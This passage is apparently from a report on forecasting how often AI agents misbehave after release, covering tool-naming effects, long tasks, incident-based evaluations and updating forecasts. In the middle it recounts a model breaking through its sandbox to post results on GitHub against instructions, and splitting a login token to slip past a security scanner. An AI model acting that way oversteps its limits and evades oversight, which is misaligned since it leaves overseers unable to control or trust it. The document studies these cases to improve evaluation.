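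Small details of a tool can matter as much as its function. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark in which an agent can choose between a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful shortcut that works. When the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, OpenAI's o4-mini misused it 59.3% of the time instead of 15.8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet 47.1% instead of 12.2%, even though the models had been told that the consequences were the same. These are 2025 models under artificial pressure, but if a tool's name can change the misuse rate almost fourfold, a relation fitted on one set of tools is unlikely to hold unchanged for another.

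### Longer tasks and evaluations built from incidents

Longer tasks raise the failure rate per task even if each action is as safe as before. If an agent has a probability $p$ of misbehaving at each of $n$ independent actions, the probability of at least one misbehavior is $1 - (1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in 10,000, this is 0.2% for a task of 20 actions and 18% for a task of 2,000. A developer who calibrates failures per task on short tasks will greatly underestimate the failure rate on long ones, and should calibrate failures per action or separate tasks by length.

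The rate per action may not stay constant either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, it was supposed to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the benchmark's public instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when blocked, so their test results did not show what a more persistent model would do.

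In another case, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the full token never appeared in what the scanner checked. A test that checks each action separately could pass every step.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new adversarial evaluations based on the failures it had observed. It reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behavior in real use, but gives no figures for the evaluation results or the behavior. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and gave users more control. Without separate results for each change, nobody outside the company can tell how well the new evaluations predicted safer behavior or how much they contributed to it.

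Evaluations built from incidents are appealing because they contain real failures in tasks of realistic length. But their scores don't measure how often failures occur in deployment, because OpenAI chose the cases, like its hard prompts, because something had gone wrong. Regression to the mean applies here as well. If a situation leads to misbehavior in one run out of ten and the developer includes it after seeing the bad run, even the old model will pass about nine out of ten further attempts. The developer should therefore run the old model on each case many times before crediting the new model with an improvement.

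### Keeping the relation up to date

The first protection is to replay traffic from the last few weeks, which reflects current tools and habits. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not show today's failures or their current rates. A few weeks of traffic is a smaller sample, so a developer may want recent weeks for common misbehaviors and a longer window for rare ones.

The forecast also needs a date and enough detail that nobody can adjust it later. When Williams and colleagues revised their registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, they left the categories, the scoring rule and the measurement window unchanged. Rates vary so much from week to week that a developer free to choose the window afterward could pick the two weeks that best match its forecast. The record should also state which candidates the developer compared and whether it trained on anything resembling the test.

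After release, the developer scores the forecast and updates the relation. How far to move depends on whether the last error was chance or a lasting change. One simple rule works with the logarithm of realized rate divided by forecast:

$$\text{new correction} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{old correction} + \lambda \times \text{latest log error}.$$

Here the latest log error is measured from the uncorrected forecast. If the old correction was a factor of 1.5 and the latest release misbehaved three times as often as the uncorrected forecast, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 gives a new factor of 1.7, and a $\lambda$ of 0.8 gives 2.6. A low $\lambda$ suits a stable relation because it averages out chance variation between releases, while a drifting relation needs a higher $\lambda$ so that the correction keeps up. If the developer has trained on the test or replaced it, starting a new fit is better than blending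 in the old one.

Forecasts for models that differ more from their predecessors need wider intervals. If the log errors after ordinary updates have a standard deviation of 0.5, a 95% interval extends by a factor of 2.7 in each direction, so a forecast of 20 per 100,000 has an interval from 7.5 to 53. For a model with new tools or much longer tasks, the developer might double the standard deviation, which widens the interval to between 2.8 and 142. The doubling is a judgment, since no developer has published enough forecasts to estimate the right increase. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, since it allows for an error of about a factor of 7 and OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. Warning signs visible before release include scores outside the past range and a jump in how often the model recognizes tests.

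When the interval is too wide to support a decision, the developer can release the model to a small share of users and count the failures. At GPT-5.4's harassment rate, grading 50,000 turns would yield about 32 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 35% with 95% confidence. Early users may not be typical, and this method is unsuitable for failures that would be unacceptable even once.
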